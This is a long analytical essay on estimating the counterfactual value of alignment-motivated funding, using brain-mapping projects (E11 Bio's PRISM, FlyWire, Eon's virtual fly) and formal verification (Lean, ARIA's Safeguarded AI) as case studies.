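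When funders have mixed motives, it is hard to say how much of the money was alignment money. Suppose the checker cost £4 million, of which an alignment donor gave £1 million, a university gave £1 million, and a government agency interested in both cybersecurity and AI safety gave £2 million. The alignment share is 25% or 75%, depending on how the evaluator classifies the agency. She should ask whether the agency would have approved the grant for cybersecurity alone, and report both figures if she can't find out. Neither figure measures how much of the checker was additional, because the other funders might not have paid anything without the donor's £1 million.

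A project's label is not much help in judging whether the work would have happened without an alignment program. Around 2020, Stanford's Center for AI Safety worked on many problems relevant to alignment without mentioning alignment. A researcher seeking funding may also add the word "safety" to a project that was going ahead anyway.

### Counting people outside the program

An evaluator who can't find a specific rival can still estimate how much relevant work outsiders were doing. An essay from about 2020 on an effective altruist forum tried this for AI safety as a whole. It argued that academics who weren't trying to solve the alignment problem might be contributing about as much to solving it as alignment researchers were.

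The model starts with 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI, and multiplies that number by the share of their work that is relevant:

Relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of AI research that makes systems more capable, and S is the share that studies the safety of current systems. CS is the fraction of capabilities work that also helps with current safety, and SL is the fraction of current safety work that also helps with long-term alignment. The essay counts each unit of this work as 80% less effective than work aimed directly at alignment.

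If, for illustration, C is 90%, S 2%, CS 5% and SL 10%, the relevant share is 0.65%, or 585 of 90,000 researchers. After the 80% discount, they are equivalent to 117 people working directly on alignment. One review of the direct work listed about 110 researchers who published in 2019, so with these values the two groups would be about equal after the discount.

Readers mainly objected that alignment needs focused attention and that people working on something else rarely help with its core problems. One reader guessed that researchers working directly on alignment did about 70% of the work by value. With the illustrative values, that would require a discount of 92%. Another thought that work on a relevant topic might be only 10% less useful when done without alignment in mind, or as much as 98% less useful.

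Readers also questioned the essay's check on its own model, a list of nine useful academic contributions over two decades. The essay rated two contributions from alignment researchers in a single year as more important than those nine. Its author replied that the nine were just examples, but agreed that some measure of productivity would be better than a headcount. The model also left out companies, and including them would increase the outside contribution.

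An evaluator can turn such a headcount into an arrival rate, λ. Suppose each equivalent researcher solves one problem a year, chosen at random from 1,000. Then λ is about 0.12 with the 80% discount, 0.53 with a 10% discount, and 0.012 with a 98% discount. At a 3% discount rate on future benefits, a program that solved one of these problems would deserve credit for about 5% of the gross value in the 10% case and 71% in the 98% case.

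For a byproduct, the discount applied to outsiders' work should depend on whether they were aiming at the byproduct itself, not at alignment. It should be little or nothing for software engineers who want a specification checker for their own work, even if they don't care about alignment. It should be much larger for logicians whose work might lead to a theorem about idealised agents only by accident.

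## Brain maps and the simulated fruit fly

The tracing procedure works well on brain maps because neuroscientists date their data releases and list their funders. The main backers of the largest maps are a medical agency, an intelligence agency, a medical charity and Google, and none of them needed alignment as a reason to fund this work.

### Who paid for the existing maps

To make a connectome, technicians usually preserve a brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software lines up the images and traces each neuron from slice to slice. People then correct the software's mistakes, a step called proofreading. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) estimates that the cost per neuron fell from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae.

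The most detailed map of mammalian brain tissue came out of an AI research program. In the mid-2010s the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, started Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS) to find out whether engineers could improve machine learning by copying how the brain computes. According to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*, NIH later shared the cost. In April 2025 the researchers published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. They had also recorded the activity of 76,000 cells while the mouse watched video clips, so they could compare the wiring with what the cells did.

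IARPA wanted more capable AI, which is a different aim from alignment. So even if nobody had cared about alignment, people interested in AI would still have put money into connectomics.

In 2023, NIH launched BRAIN CONNECTS, a program that grew out of MICrONS and aims to map the whole mouse brain, and the human brain at a lower resolution. NIH funded it for medical reasons, expecting the work to improve diagnosis and treatments such as deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease. The first round was 11 grants worth a projected $150 million over five years, with collaborators at more than 40 institutions. Five of the projects develop electron microscopy for the mouse brain, three use genetic barcodes to trace neurons, and three image the brains of humans and other primates.

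NIH also supports FlyWire, the consortium that published a complete wiring diagram, or connectome, of an adult fruit fly's brain in October 2024. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) lists three NIH grants for FlyWire to the Princeton neuroscientists Mala Murthy and Sebastian Seung. That diagram covered only the brain. In June 2026 an international team published a map that also shows how a fly's nervous system connects to its body. In *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new embodied connectome reveals*, an article on the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, team member Rachel Wilson of Harvard said earlier connectomes were like "a brain in a vat".

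In September 2026 the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's Janelia Research Campus, Google and other partners released a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord. The map includes more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, and anyone can download it. Januszewski and Jain (2026) describe it in *A connectomics milestone* as the result of a ten-year partnership. They hope such maps will eventually help doctors treat Alzheimer's disease, depression and schizophrenia, and they don't mention AI safety.

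### Money tied to emulation and AI safety

It is hard to total the money that depends on an interest in emulation or alignment, but few people work on emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work on it directly, and probably no more than 5,000 even with neighbouring areas of neuroscience, hardware and software included. In their report, which the Fieldcrest Foundation funded, they give basic science and medicine as motives for emulation, and then the hope that AI with a brain-like design would be easier to align.

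E11 Bio, a nonprofit in Alameda, California, is the clearest link between brain mapping and AI safety. It began in 2021 as a focused research organisation, a nonprofit start-up that hires a full-time team to build one tool within a limited time. Convergent Research's *E11 Bio* lists four donors: Eric and Wendy Schmidt, the Hearst Foundations, James Fickel, and the Riley and Susan Bechtel Foundation. It also lists four aims, and AI safety appears only in the last, alongside brain simulation and brain-inspired AI.

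E11's director, Andrew Payne, gives a similar mixture of reasons in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (2024). He hopes for more capable AI, safer AI, treatments for brain disorders and detailed simulations of brain circuits. A donor who cared about any one of these could have paid for the same microscopes. Convergent Research's list doesn't include amounts or reasons, so an evaluator can't use it to calculate an alignment share.

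E11 also had academic partners with their own funders. It developed its method with the laboratories of Sam Rodriques at the Francis Crick Institute in London, Ed Boyden at MIT and Joergen Kornfeld at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Intelligence. Park, Sheridan and colleagues (2025) report in *Combinatorial protein barcodes enable self-correcting neuron tracing with nanoscale molecular context* that the Crick had money from Cancer Research UK, the Medical Research Council and Wellcome. Boyden's laboratory had five NIH grants and money from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, Open Philanthropy and several others. Open Philanthropy has funded both AI safety and biomedical research, so we can't tell from the list why it gave.

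### How E11's method works

E11 designed its method, PRISM, mainly to reduce proofreading. Payne cites estimates of $7 billion to $21 billion for mapping one mouse brain with electron microscopes, and attributes more than 95% of the cost to proofreading. In the MICrONS data, about 1,500 finished neurons needed more than a million corrections.

The software makes so many mistakes because neurons look alike in a grey image. Payne compares the problem to following one line on a black-and-white subway map. PRISM gives the lines different colours, in four steps:

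1. The researchers make 18 versions of a fluorescent protein, each with a different short tag, and load each version into a carrier virus. They inject the mixture into a mouse's brain, where each neuron picks up a random selection of the viruses and fills with the corresponding proteins. Since each tag is either present or absent, there are 2¹⁸ − 1 = 262,143 possible barcodes.
2. They embed slices of the brain in a gel and swell it to five times its original width. An ordinary light microscope can then pick out details a few tens of nanometres across.
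3. They add antibodies that stick to some of the tags, photograph the tissue, wash the antibodies out and start again with others. Seven rounds reveal all 18 tags and five proteins found at synapses.
4. Software uses the barcodes to find the borders between neurons, and then to rejoin pieces of the same neuron that it had wrongly split.

In a pilot study of a mouse's hippocampus, 80% of the cells had a unique barcode. Software traced neurons about eight times as far before making a mistake as it did with a single fluorescent label. Payne, Sheridan and colleagues (2025), in *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing*, attribute a fourfold improvement to the better borders and the rest to rejoining the pieces.

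The eightfold figure applies to neurons that carried the labels and is relative to single-colour light microscopy, not electron microscopy. The pilot covered only about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre, and a whole mouse brain is 50,000 times larger.

### What was new in PRISM

Most of the ingredients came from earlier academic work. In 2007 neuroscientists published Brainbow, which colours neurons with random mixtures of fluorescent proteins, but a microscope can distinguish at most a few hundred such colours. Other researchers labelled neurons with RNA barcodes, which allow far more combinations, but there isn't enough RNA throughout the cell to show its shape. By 2018 geneticists were using combinations of protein tags to tell cells apart in screening experiments. Boyden and two colleagues had published the swelling technique, expansion microscopy, in 2015.

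PRISM introduced labels that are both numerous and fill the whole neuron, along with the antibodies, chemistry and software needed to read them. Park and colleagues estimate that the pilot used about 100,000 different barcodes, at least 750 times as many labels as earlier colour methods allowed. The three barcoding projects in the first round of BRAIN CONNECTS were developing DNA sequencing tools instead, and no rival seems to have been building PRISM's protein-based design.

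But most users want accurate tracing by any method. Google researchers released a tracing system, PATHFINDER, in May 2025, and Januszewski and Jain say training it on artificial neurons has since made it faster and more accurate. A separate team including Jain had shown by 2024 that expansion microscopy could reveal the wiring of mammalian brain tissue without protein barcodes, and Payne planned to build on that work. PRISM has an advantage when a slice is missing or damaged, because a barcode can identify the same neuron on both sides of the gap. Park and colleagues reconnected neurons across gaps of hundreds of micrometres.

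The history allows a rough estimate of the arrival rate for protein barcodes. Most of the ingredients had been published by 2018, and no rival version had appeared when E11 announced PRISM in December 2024. The chance of six years without a rival would be only 5% at a rate of 0.5 a year, compared with 30% at 0.2 and 55% at 0.1. The two lower rates are therefore more plausible, unless rivals held back because E11 was already working on the problem. For cheaper proofreading by any method, a rate of 0.5 or more seems reasonable, because Google and several NIH-funded teams want it too.

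If a rival would have arrived at a rate of 0.1 to 0.2 a year, then with a 3% discount rate the program added 13% to 23% of the value of protein barcoding, assuming the tool stays useful forever. If its usefulness falls by 10% a year, the share rises to 39% to 57%, because a rival arriving years later would have added less value.

E11 can't claim all of that, since Payne and colleagues write that all the partners helped to conceive PRISM and develop its early methods. Rodriques and Sung Yun Park led the imaging. Without E11, the three laboratories might have produced a slower version with charity and NIH money. E11 supplied full-time engineers and released the DNA constructs, code and data, although it has applied for a patent. An academic group could have released the same materials, but might not have had the staff to make them easy to use.

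### Whether anyone else would map a whole brain

In August 2025, E11 Bio posted Marblestone and Payne's proposal for five mammalian brain maps, which explicitly argues that the maps wouldn't be made otherwise. They say companies won't pay for an open map because it is a public good, and no drug company could capture most of the benefit. They also say academic laboratories can't assign dozens of engineers to a single five-year goal, because careers depend on tenure and grants run out. Both have a stake in the conclusion, since Marblestone co-founded Convergent Research, which pioneered the kind of organisation they recommend, and Payne runs E11, whose technology the project would use.

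The male fly map is partial evidence against the claim about companies. Google contributed staff and software to an open map for ten years, and gave away the tool people use to view it. But Janelia led the project, and a mouse brain is about 6,500 times larger than a fly's. Google's record makes it a likely partner in a mouse map, but is weaker evidence that a company would lead one and pay for it.

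Academics have done better than the argument implies. MICrONS involved hundreds of researchers at several institutions, and BRAIN CONNECTS aims to map the whole mouse brain. However, MICrONS took about ten years to map one five-hundredth of a mouse brain. NIH also divided its $150 million among 11 projects that mostly develop tools, whereas Marblestone and Payne would give the same sum to one organisation and require it to deliver five maps. They think a mouse map could soon cost about $30 million, and later ones less because the team could reuse the equipment.

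Janelia's success supports the view that large brain maps benefit from unusual institutions, since it is neither a company nor a university. But a medical charity created Janelia without any appeal to alignment.

Forecasts give some idea of how much time an alignment program might save. In about 2023, a software engineer in the Princeton laboratory behind FlyWire thought a whole mouse connectome was possible in roughly a decade, which he or she called somewhat optimistic. Payne predicted in December 2024 that E11 could have one within five years if it imaged about ten times more volume each year. At that pace, going from its pilot to a whole brain would take 4.7 years. If both forecasts were right, E11 would produce the map about four years earlier. That estimate is probably too high, since Payne was recruiting partners and few projects of this kind grow tenfold every year.

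### The cortex and the reward circuits

Even if someone else would have mapped the mouse brain, an alignment program could change which parts people study first. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher whose work is on Marblestone and Payne's reading list, has argued that this order matters. He thinks the cortex and a few other regions run general learning algorithms, while the hypothalamus and brainstem produce the drives that steer learning, including social instincts. If neuroscientists understand the learning algorithms first, engineers may be able to build powerful brain-like AI without knowing how to make it compassionate.

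Byrnes believes that nearly all the best researchers with a talent for algorithms study the brain's learning regions. He expects connectomes to help more with neglected regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. Much of the wiring in the cortex reflects what a particular animal has learned, and reveals little about how it learned. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of specialised circuits, and researchers could learn a good deal about what each one does from a detailed map.

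The funded projects partly support Byrnes. IARPA put "cortical networks" in the name of its program and mapped visual cortex, as one would expect of an agency interested in learning algorithms. But one of the 11 BRAIN CONNECTS grants is for mapping the human brainstem. It probably won't provide the synapse-level detail Byrnes wants, because it belongs to a group of projects in which NIH wants to chart the fibres between brain regions in humans and other primates. Medicine also gives people a reason to study some of these circuits. Marblestone and Payne point out that the hypothalamus is already a target for obesity drugs, and Byrnes accepts that its hunger circuits are well studied because of obesity.

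E11 had not changed the direction of brain mapping by the time it released PRISM. It tested the method on the hippocampus, whose well-understood circuits make tracing easier to check. That was a sensible choice for a new tool, but a medical funder could have chosen the same region.

A complete mouse map would include the hypothalamus and brainstem whoever paid for it. If BRAIN CONNECTS succeeds, a program that maps the reward circuits of mice first will only have produced those maps sooner than NIH's teams would have. Alignment money would make a more lasting difference to which species researchers choose, which molecules they label, and which questions they use the data to answer. Marblestone and Payne plan to label reward circuits in the third year and to invite alignment researchers in the fourth to search the maps for circuits that steer behaviour. Other funders seem least likely to pay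 for these parts of the plan and the work on voles and mole-rats.

### When mainstream money disappears

All these estimates depend on mainstream funders continuing to pay. In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled two BRAIN CONNECTS grants to Harvard-led teams, which had provided $3.3 million and $1.1 million the year before. The teams had planned to map 10 cubic millimetres of a mouse's hippocampal formation, ten times the largest volume anyone had studied at that resolution. According to The Transmitter's *Multisite connectome teams lose federal funding as result of Harvard cuts*, researchers at Princeton, Cambridge, the Allen Institute and Google shared responsibility for some of the work.

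The administration accused Harvard of failing to confront race discrimination and antisemitism, and terminated or froze more than $3.2 billion of its federal grants and contracts. Because the decision had nothing to do with connectomics, an evaluator can treat the cancellation much like the frozen grant in the specification checker example and look at what the teams did next.

Harvard offered to replace up to 80% of lost grants until June 2026, and the teams asked whether they could move their funding to another institution. Seung hoped for money from Harvard but expected it to last only a limited time. In September 2026 Januszewski and Jain mentioned a current project to map part of the mouse brain. This may be the same work, in which case the cancellation only delayed the map.

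The risk of further cuts makes an alternative source of maps more valuable. Suppose a map of the whole mouse brain is worth $10 million a year and mainstream teams would otherwise produce it at a rate of 0.1 a year. A program that released one now would add $77 million at a 3% discount rate. If political decisions also have a one-in-five chance of reducing the rate to 0.02, the expected added value rises to about $102 million.

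A program has that extra value only if it would survive the same cuts. Marblestone and Payne want $30 million a year from Congress through the National Science Foundation, another federal agency, so a political dispute could end their project too. E11's private funding is less exposed to this risk, though donors can also change their minds.

### The parts of Eon's fly

In early March 2026, a co-founder of Eon Systems, a San Francisco neurotechnology company, posted a video of a virtual fruit fly that walks towards food, stops to clean itself, continues and begins to eat. According to Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, Eon's chief executive then seemed to confirm on X that the company had uploaded a fly, and the claim quickly drew millions of views. Carboncopies is a nonprofit that promotes brain emulation research, so it had no objection to the goal.

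On 10 March, Eon Systems explained how the fly worked. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) calls the project an "integration effort" and credits the academics whose maps and models the company used.

| Part | Source | Role in the video |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring diagram | FlyWire, 2024 | Specifies how about 140,000 neurons connect |
| Brain model | Philip Shiu and colleagues, 2024 | Calculates which neurons fire |
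| Vision model | Janne Lappalainen and colleagues, 2024 | Predicts activity in the visual system, with little effect on behaviour |
| Body | NeuroMechFly, from the Swiss university EPFL | Simulates 87 joints and supplies the basis for walking |
| Links between brain and body | Eon, 2026 | Turn sensations into neural activity, and neural activity into commands |

In the simple brain model, each neuron adds up the signals it receives while its charge slowly leaks away, and it fires when the total reaches a threshold. The number of synapses between two neurons sets the strength of their connection, and the sending neuron's chemical messenger determines whether the signal excites or inhibits the receiver. Shiu's team had already used the model, without a body, to simulate feeding and antennal grooming. Shiu now heads engineering at Eon.

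Eon's software passes information between the brain and the body every 15 milliseconds. When the fly touches sugar, the software activates its taste neurons, and when virtual dust builds up, it activates touch neurons in the antennae. The software then reads a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the rest of the body. Two types, DNa01 and DNa02, control steering, and a third, oDN1, controls forward speed. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, turn those commands into leg movements.

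A real fly has more than a thousand descending neurons, but Eon's team used only a few and chose by hand how strongly each should affect the body. The team compares this to predicting where a car will go from the steering wheel, accelerator and brake, without simulating the engine. It also admits that the visual activity was somewhat "decorative", and that the demonstration doesn't prove that wiring alone can reproduce a fly's behaviour.

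### The digital sphinx

Carboncopies objected that the walking came from the body model, which could make even random signals look like fly behaviour. The brain model switched ready-made movements on and off. The virtual world was also so simple that the fly may have had only one sensible thing to do at each moment. Carboncopies called the result a clever integration of earlier work, but wanted evidence that activity inside the model matches activity in a living fly.

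About two weeks after the video, Bing Brunton of the University of Washington and her colleagues posted a related experiment. They connected a simulation of a nematode worm's nervous system, which has about 300 neurons, to a virtual fly's body. They then trained an artificial network to translate activity in the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs, using deep reinforcement learning, which improves a network's behaviour by trial and error. The fly walked, and the team called the combination a digital sphinx, after the mythical creature with parts from different animals.

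The sphinx shows that a realistic walk is poor evidence that the brain model behind it is accurate, because a trained translator can get useful signals from a model of the wrong animal's brain. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga of Janelia says that a random network might have worked in Eon's fly too, and that nobody could check because Eon hadn't published the details. Shiu partly agreed, and said he might prefer to call the fly a digital twin or an embodied model.

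Accounts differ on how closely the sphinx resembles Eon's fly. The Transmitter reports that Eon also used deep reinforcement learning to join the parts, whereas Eon describes controllers trained by imitation and links that its team chose by hand. If Eon's description is right, its brain model contributed even less to the details of walking than the worm's did, because it sent only general commands such as "turn" or "go faster".

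Another group had already compared real wiring with shuffled wiring. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a controller at Tsinghua University from the FlyWire connectome and trained it to make a virtual fly walk, turn and fly. They trained two alternative controllers in the same way: one with the connections shuffled so that each neuron kept the same number of connections, and one that was an ordinary neural network. In the hardest turning test, the average angle error was 8.3 degrees with the real wiring, 13.6 degrees with the shuffled wiring and 13.9 degrees with the ordinary network. The other networks could learn the task, but the fly's own wiring helped.

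Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, later tested what the wiring can do without training, using the newer female and male maps, which include the nerve cord. Sugar made both virtual flies extend their mouthparts in every run, and their legs resisted a push. Neither fly could hold itself up or coordinate six legs, and walking required an engineered controller. Muñoz Arias also rebuilt another group's simulated fly that navigated by smell. It succeeded because of a hand-written rule that took a single number from the neural network.

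### What Eon added

Every part of the fly was necessary for the video, but others could have replaced Eon's contribution much more easily than FlyWire's. Neither Eon nor the Tsinghua team could have built the same fly without the FlyWire map. The map, the brain model and the body would still have been available for anyone to combine if Eon had not been involved.

Several other people had the same idea as Eon. The Tsinghua team released its paper in February 2026, weeks before the video. *The embodied brain* (2026), an academic review of combined brain and body models, cites that paper. Brunton had reviewed several grant applications for similar projects and said that "lots of people have had this idea". As a critic, she had some reason to play down Eon's originality, but the Tsinghua paper is independent evidence.

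In March, Eon said it would be useful to add the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord to its model. By November, *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* and Muñoz Arias's paper had both used maps that include the nerve cord. Muñoz Arias's paper cites Eon, so it doesn't prove there was an independent rival, but it does suggest that a capable academic could do this kind of integration without Eon's help once the maps were public.

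An arrival rate of about 1 a year therefore seems reasonable for a fly that combines several behaviours. At that rate, Eon added about 3% of the integration's value. Eon's version differed somewhat from the Tsinghua fly, which walked and flew but didn't groom or eat. The Eon fly has limited value as a research tool while other scientists lack the details to reproduce it.

Publicity may have been Eon's larger contribution. The video showed millions of people what connectomes might be used for, and could attract money and researchers to the field. Carboncopies fears that exaggerated claims will instead discredit the field, as happened with cold fusion. The video also led to some useful criticism appearing sooner. Brunton's team had started the sphinx project in December, but after seeing the video she rushed to include the project in a conference talk and worked on the paper during the flight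 there.

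## Proof assistants and formal modelling tools

Like Eon, ARIA's Safeguarded AI program combines parts that other people made, but its parts have a longer history. Lean, the most widely used proof assistant, is 11 years older than the program. Before judging what Safeguarded AI added, an evaluator needs to know who was already paying for proof-checking software and why.

### From finding bugs to checking mathematics

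Lean checks each step of a proof with a small program called the kernel, which is about 8,000 lines long. The rest of the system can suggest steps, but if the kernel is correct, a mistake elsewhere won't make Lean accept a false theorem.

Leonardo de Moura began Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013, mainly because of a problem with software verification. He had earlier built Z3, which automatically searches for solutions to logical formulas and had helped Microsoft find thousands of bugs. Other tools used Z3 to prove code correct, but according to de Moura's *The Making of Lean* (2025), those proofs were hard to inspect, often broke after small changes, and didn't scale to large programs. He wanted to combine automatic search with proofs that people could read and guide.

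Few people saw the need for Lean at first. A reviewer of the first paper on it asked why anyone needed another proof assistant when Coq, Isabelle and Mizar already existed, and the paper was a failure. As late as 2016, de Moura was the only person working on Lean full-time.

Mathematicians gave Lean a second purpose. Jeremy Avigad, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its first user within months. In 2017, users started Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems, and soon moved it to its own repository so it could grow separately from Lean. Once someone adds a theorem, others can use it without proving it again. By January 2025, the current version of Mathlib had received more than 20,000 contributions.

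In late 2020, the mathematician Peter Scholze asked Lean's users to check a proof that he had "small lingering doubts" about. A team led by Johan Commelin verified the part that worried him by May 2021 and the whole proof by July 2022.

Mathlib also turned out to be useful for software. Amazon's SampCert is a library of code for publishing statistics without exposing any one person's data. Its proofs rely on Mathlib for Fourier analysis, number theory and topology, and its lead developer says SampCert would not exist without Mathlib. This benefit to Amazon was a byproduct, since the mathematicians who built Mathlib had no particular interest in data privacy.

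AI gave Lean a third purpose. In 2019, de Moura lost the manager who had protected the project at Microsoft. He credits a colleague, Daniel Selsam, with saving Lean by proposing the IMO Grand Challenge, a contest to build an AI system that could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Selsam planned to use Lean, and the laboratory's director loved the idea. By early 2022, OpenAI and Meta were also using Lean to attempt the challenge.

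### Who paid for Lean

Microsoft's enthusiasm didn't last. OpenAI showed GPT-4 to Microsoft's leaders in August 2022, and they soon turned their attention to it. The economy was also slowing, and Microsoft cancelled the job it had planned for Sebastian Ullrich, Lean's other main developer. De Moura left in March 2023 and took a job at Amazon Web Services a few weeks later. It was unclear who would pay to maintain Lean.

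Convergent Research, the organisation that helped create E11 Bio, approached de Moura and Ullrich in 2021. In July 2023, the two founded the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO) under its umbrella, with five years of funding. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* quotes de Moura on this funding: "Without this money, it would be impossible to run."

By December 2025, Lean FRO had 19 people. De Moura's *The State of Lean* (2026) reports more than 90,000 installations of Lean's extension for a popular code editor since the start of 2024, and more than 50 university courses that use Lean.

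| Donor | Gift | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Charles Hoskinson, 2021 | $20m to Carnegie Mellon | A centre focused on Lean |
| Simons Foundation International, by 2023 | $5m to Lean FRO | Trust and collaboration in mathematics |
| Alex Gerko, 2025 | $5m to Lean FRO and $5m to Mathlib | Wider use of Lean, and AI for mathematics |
| Harmonic, an AI company, 2026 | Undisclosed | Formal reasoning and mathematical AI |
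| Amazon, 2026 | Lean FRO's largest donation so far | No reason listed |
| Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Richard Merkin Foundation | Undisclosed | No reason listed |

None of the stated reasons for funding Lean is alignment. The Simons Foundation emphasises that mathematicians can't personally check every result they use, so they tend to rely on authors and journals they already trust. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko* says Gerko's gift will make Lean easier to use and provide data and infrastructure for AI tools that help mathematicians. Lean FRO's *About* says the organisation aims to support mathematics, software and hardware verification, and AI-assisted theorem proving. Sloan, Merkin and Amazon may have had other motives, but Amazon has an obvious commercial one, because it uses Lean to verify its own software.

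Convergent Research has the closest connection to alignment. Its chief executive, Adam Marblestone, co-wrote the proposal to map five mammalian brains for alignment, but when he welcomed Gerko's gift, he spoke only of helping mathematicians. De Moura has described Lean as infrastructure for "trustworthy AI", by which he seems to mean AI whose proofs and code people can check. Such checking could help with safety, but Lean's users would want it even if they had no concerns about an AI system's goals.

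Donors who care about alignment have given Lean very little. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn and others on grants for humanity's long-term survival, recommended at most $75,000 in 2026 for a Stanford project called "Lean Verification for Safe AI". That is about 0.2% of the $35 million from Hoskinson, Simons and Gerko. The fund recommended no grants to Lean FRO in its main rounds from 2024 to 2026.

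Lean would therefore almost certainly exist without alignment programs. But its history shows that useful software can come close to losing its funding. If an alignment donor had funded Lean when de Moura left Microsoft, that donor could have claimed to have saved it, although we now know that other donors would have funded it only about four months later.

### Verified software before Safeguarded AI

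Some software engineers had proved important programs correct long before Safeguarded AI began. Ammann cites two examples from 2009. The first is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can do). The second is CompCert, a compiler proved to preserve a program's meaning when translating it into machine code.

Ammann also cites HACMS, a program run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, as evidence that this approach can work outside the laboratory. Security experts repeatedly attacked real systems, including a manned helicopter, that contained verified components such as seL4, and the components held up. DARPA ran the program for military security, and a 2017 paper that Ammann cites describes the program's aim as eliminating bugs that attackers could exploit.

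These successes make Safeguarded AI more plausible, but they also show that others supported its goal. ARIA argues for a new program because the work needed for a proof has grown too quickly with the size of the software. AI might remove much of that work.

Technology companies are pursuing the same opportunity. At Microsoft, engineers write cryptographic code in the programming language Rust, a tool called Aeneas translates it into Lean, and other engineers write the proofs. Whenever the code changes, Microsoft's systems repeat the translation and check that the proofs still work. In June 2026, a start-up called Pramaana Labs announced $27 million from investors for verification with Lean.

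Independent demand is therefore strongest in cybersecurity, ARIA's first application. ARIA could still influence which systems get verified. A cloud company has good reason to check its own encryption, but less reason to check a water utility's control software. Ammann lists water systems among the possible applications, and a project there could have a direction effect even if it used the same tools Microsoft uses.

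### What Safeguarded AI pays for

Ammann lists 22 theory projects, mostly at universities, of which 15 are active and seven have closed. Together, the teams are supposed to produce one mathematical language in which to describe systems, their safety requirements, and evidence that the systems meet those requirements.

An electricity grid shows why this is difficult. Voltages change continuously, but switches are either on or off. Demand is partly random, and engineers may not know enough about a future heatwave to give it a reliable probability. One of the controllers might be a neural network. Researchers have good methods for each of these, but the methods are hard to combine. Ammann compares the hoped-for language to the relational model that Edgar Codd proposed in 1970, which became the foundation for most modern databases.

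The evidence that a system is safe often takes the form of a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check. Suppose a controller keeps a room near its target temperature, and x is the difference between the two. The controller changes x at the rate dx/dt = −2x. To prove that the difference will disappear, consider V = x², which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else:

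dV/dt = 2x · dx/dt = −4x²

This is negative whenever x is not zero, so V keeps falling and the room approaches its target. V is called a Lyapunov function. Finding one by hand is easy for a single room but may be impractical for a grid with neural controllers. A neural network can instead propose a function for a small, trusted program to check. If the proposal is wrong, the check fails and the search continues.

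This method also predates Safeguarded AI. Alessandro Abate, Mirco Giacobbe and two colleagues published a paper on neural Lyapunov functions in 2021. Abate and Giacobbe now each lead a Safeguarded AI project, so ARIA is partly helping established researchers extend their existing work. Outside alignment programs, control engineers and computer scientists are the groups most directly driving this work.

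Without ARIA, the individual methods may have been more likely to appear than a combination of them. University researchers usually have separate grants and good reasons to develop their own approaches, whereas ARIA has asked the teams to work towards a shared definition of the language. Suppose the language needs five components, and other people have a 50% chance of producing each one within five years. If those chances are independent, the chance that all five will exist by then is about 3%, and somebody would still have to combine them. The real chance is probably higher, because progress on one component often helps with another. Still, other people could produce close rivals to every component without combining them.

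### Proof tools for fleets of AI agents

Ammann also wants to redesign the software that stores and checks proofs. People usually write proofs in text files and combine their changes by comparing lines of text, which becomes awkward when thousands of AI agents work on the same project. In ARIA's design, definitions and proofs would be structured entries in a database, which could reject any theorem that lacks a valid proof. Each agent would work on its own copy, and the database would later merge the results. It would also record failed attempts so that other agents could avoid repeating them.

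Lean FRO and the companies that use Lean are the closest independent driver. Lean FRO reports in its roadmap for September 2026 to February 2027 that customers have asked for AI-agent tools to come with Lean as standard. It already has a preview of one, lean-beam, and plans to turn it into a finished product. It is also improving error messages for agents and people, and making it easier to recheck a proof with several independently written kernels.

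Lean FRO is also testing AI-written libraries. In its Tau Ceti project, mathematicians choose the goals, AI agents write the proofs, and other AI systems review them before the proofs are added to the library. In Hex, people write specifications for algebra software, and agents write the code and the proofs that it is correct. Ordinary tools for AI-assisted proof would therefore exist without ARIA, and an arrival rate of at least 1 a year seems reasonable for them.

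ARIA's database is more distinctive, because Lean FRO is mostly improving an existing system rather than replacing it. A new design might work much better if agents need to share and query millions of proofs, but it would have to attract users who already rely on Lean and Mathlib. If they stayed with Lean, ARIA's database would be new but add little value.

ARIA's licensing policy could mean that the database adds more to what would have existed anyway. Tooling work in the program is open-source or permissively licensed by default, although applications can be proprietary. An AI company might build a similar database for its own agents and never release it. Outside users would still need ARIA's version, so only a publicly available alternative should count towards λ. Open licensing makes less difference for the other tools, because Lean is already open-source and academics often release their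 software.

Another part of the program is about deciding what to prove. A computer can check that a grid controller keeps the risk of a blackout below 1%, but people have to decide whether 1% is acceptable. Ammann wants methods that let affected people help make such choices, and ways for a company to share a proof without revealing private information. Researchers in economics and cryptography have relevant ideas, but a company that sells proof software has little reason to organise public discussions about risk. ARIA may be adding something here that wouldn't otherwise exist, though its value depends on whether regulators or companies use it.

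### A theory of systems made from parts

The double operadic theory of systems is one of the program's main mathematical products. In *Towards a double operadic theory of systems*, Libkind and Myers (2025) define a general way to connect and compare systems. Their paper acknowledges ARIA's funding.

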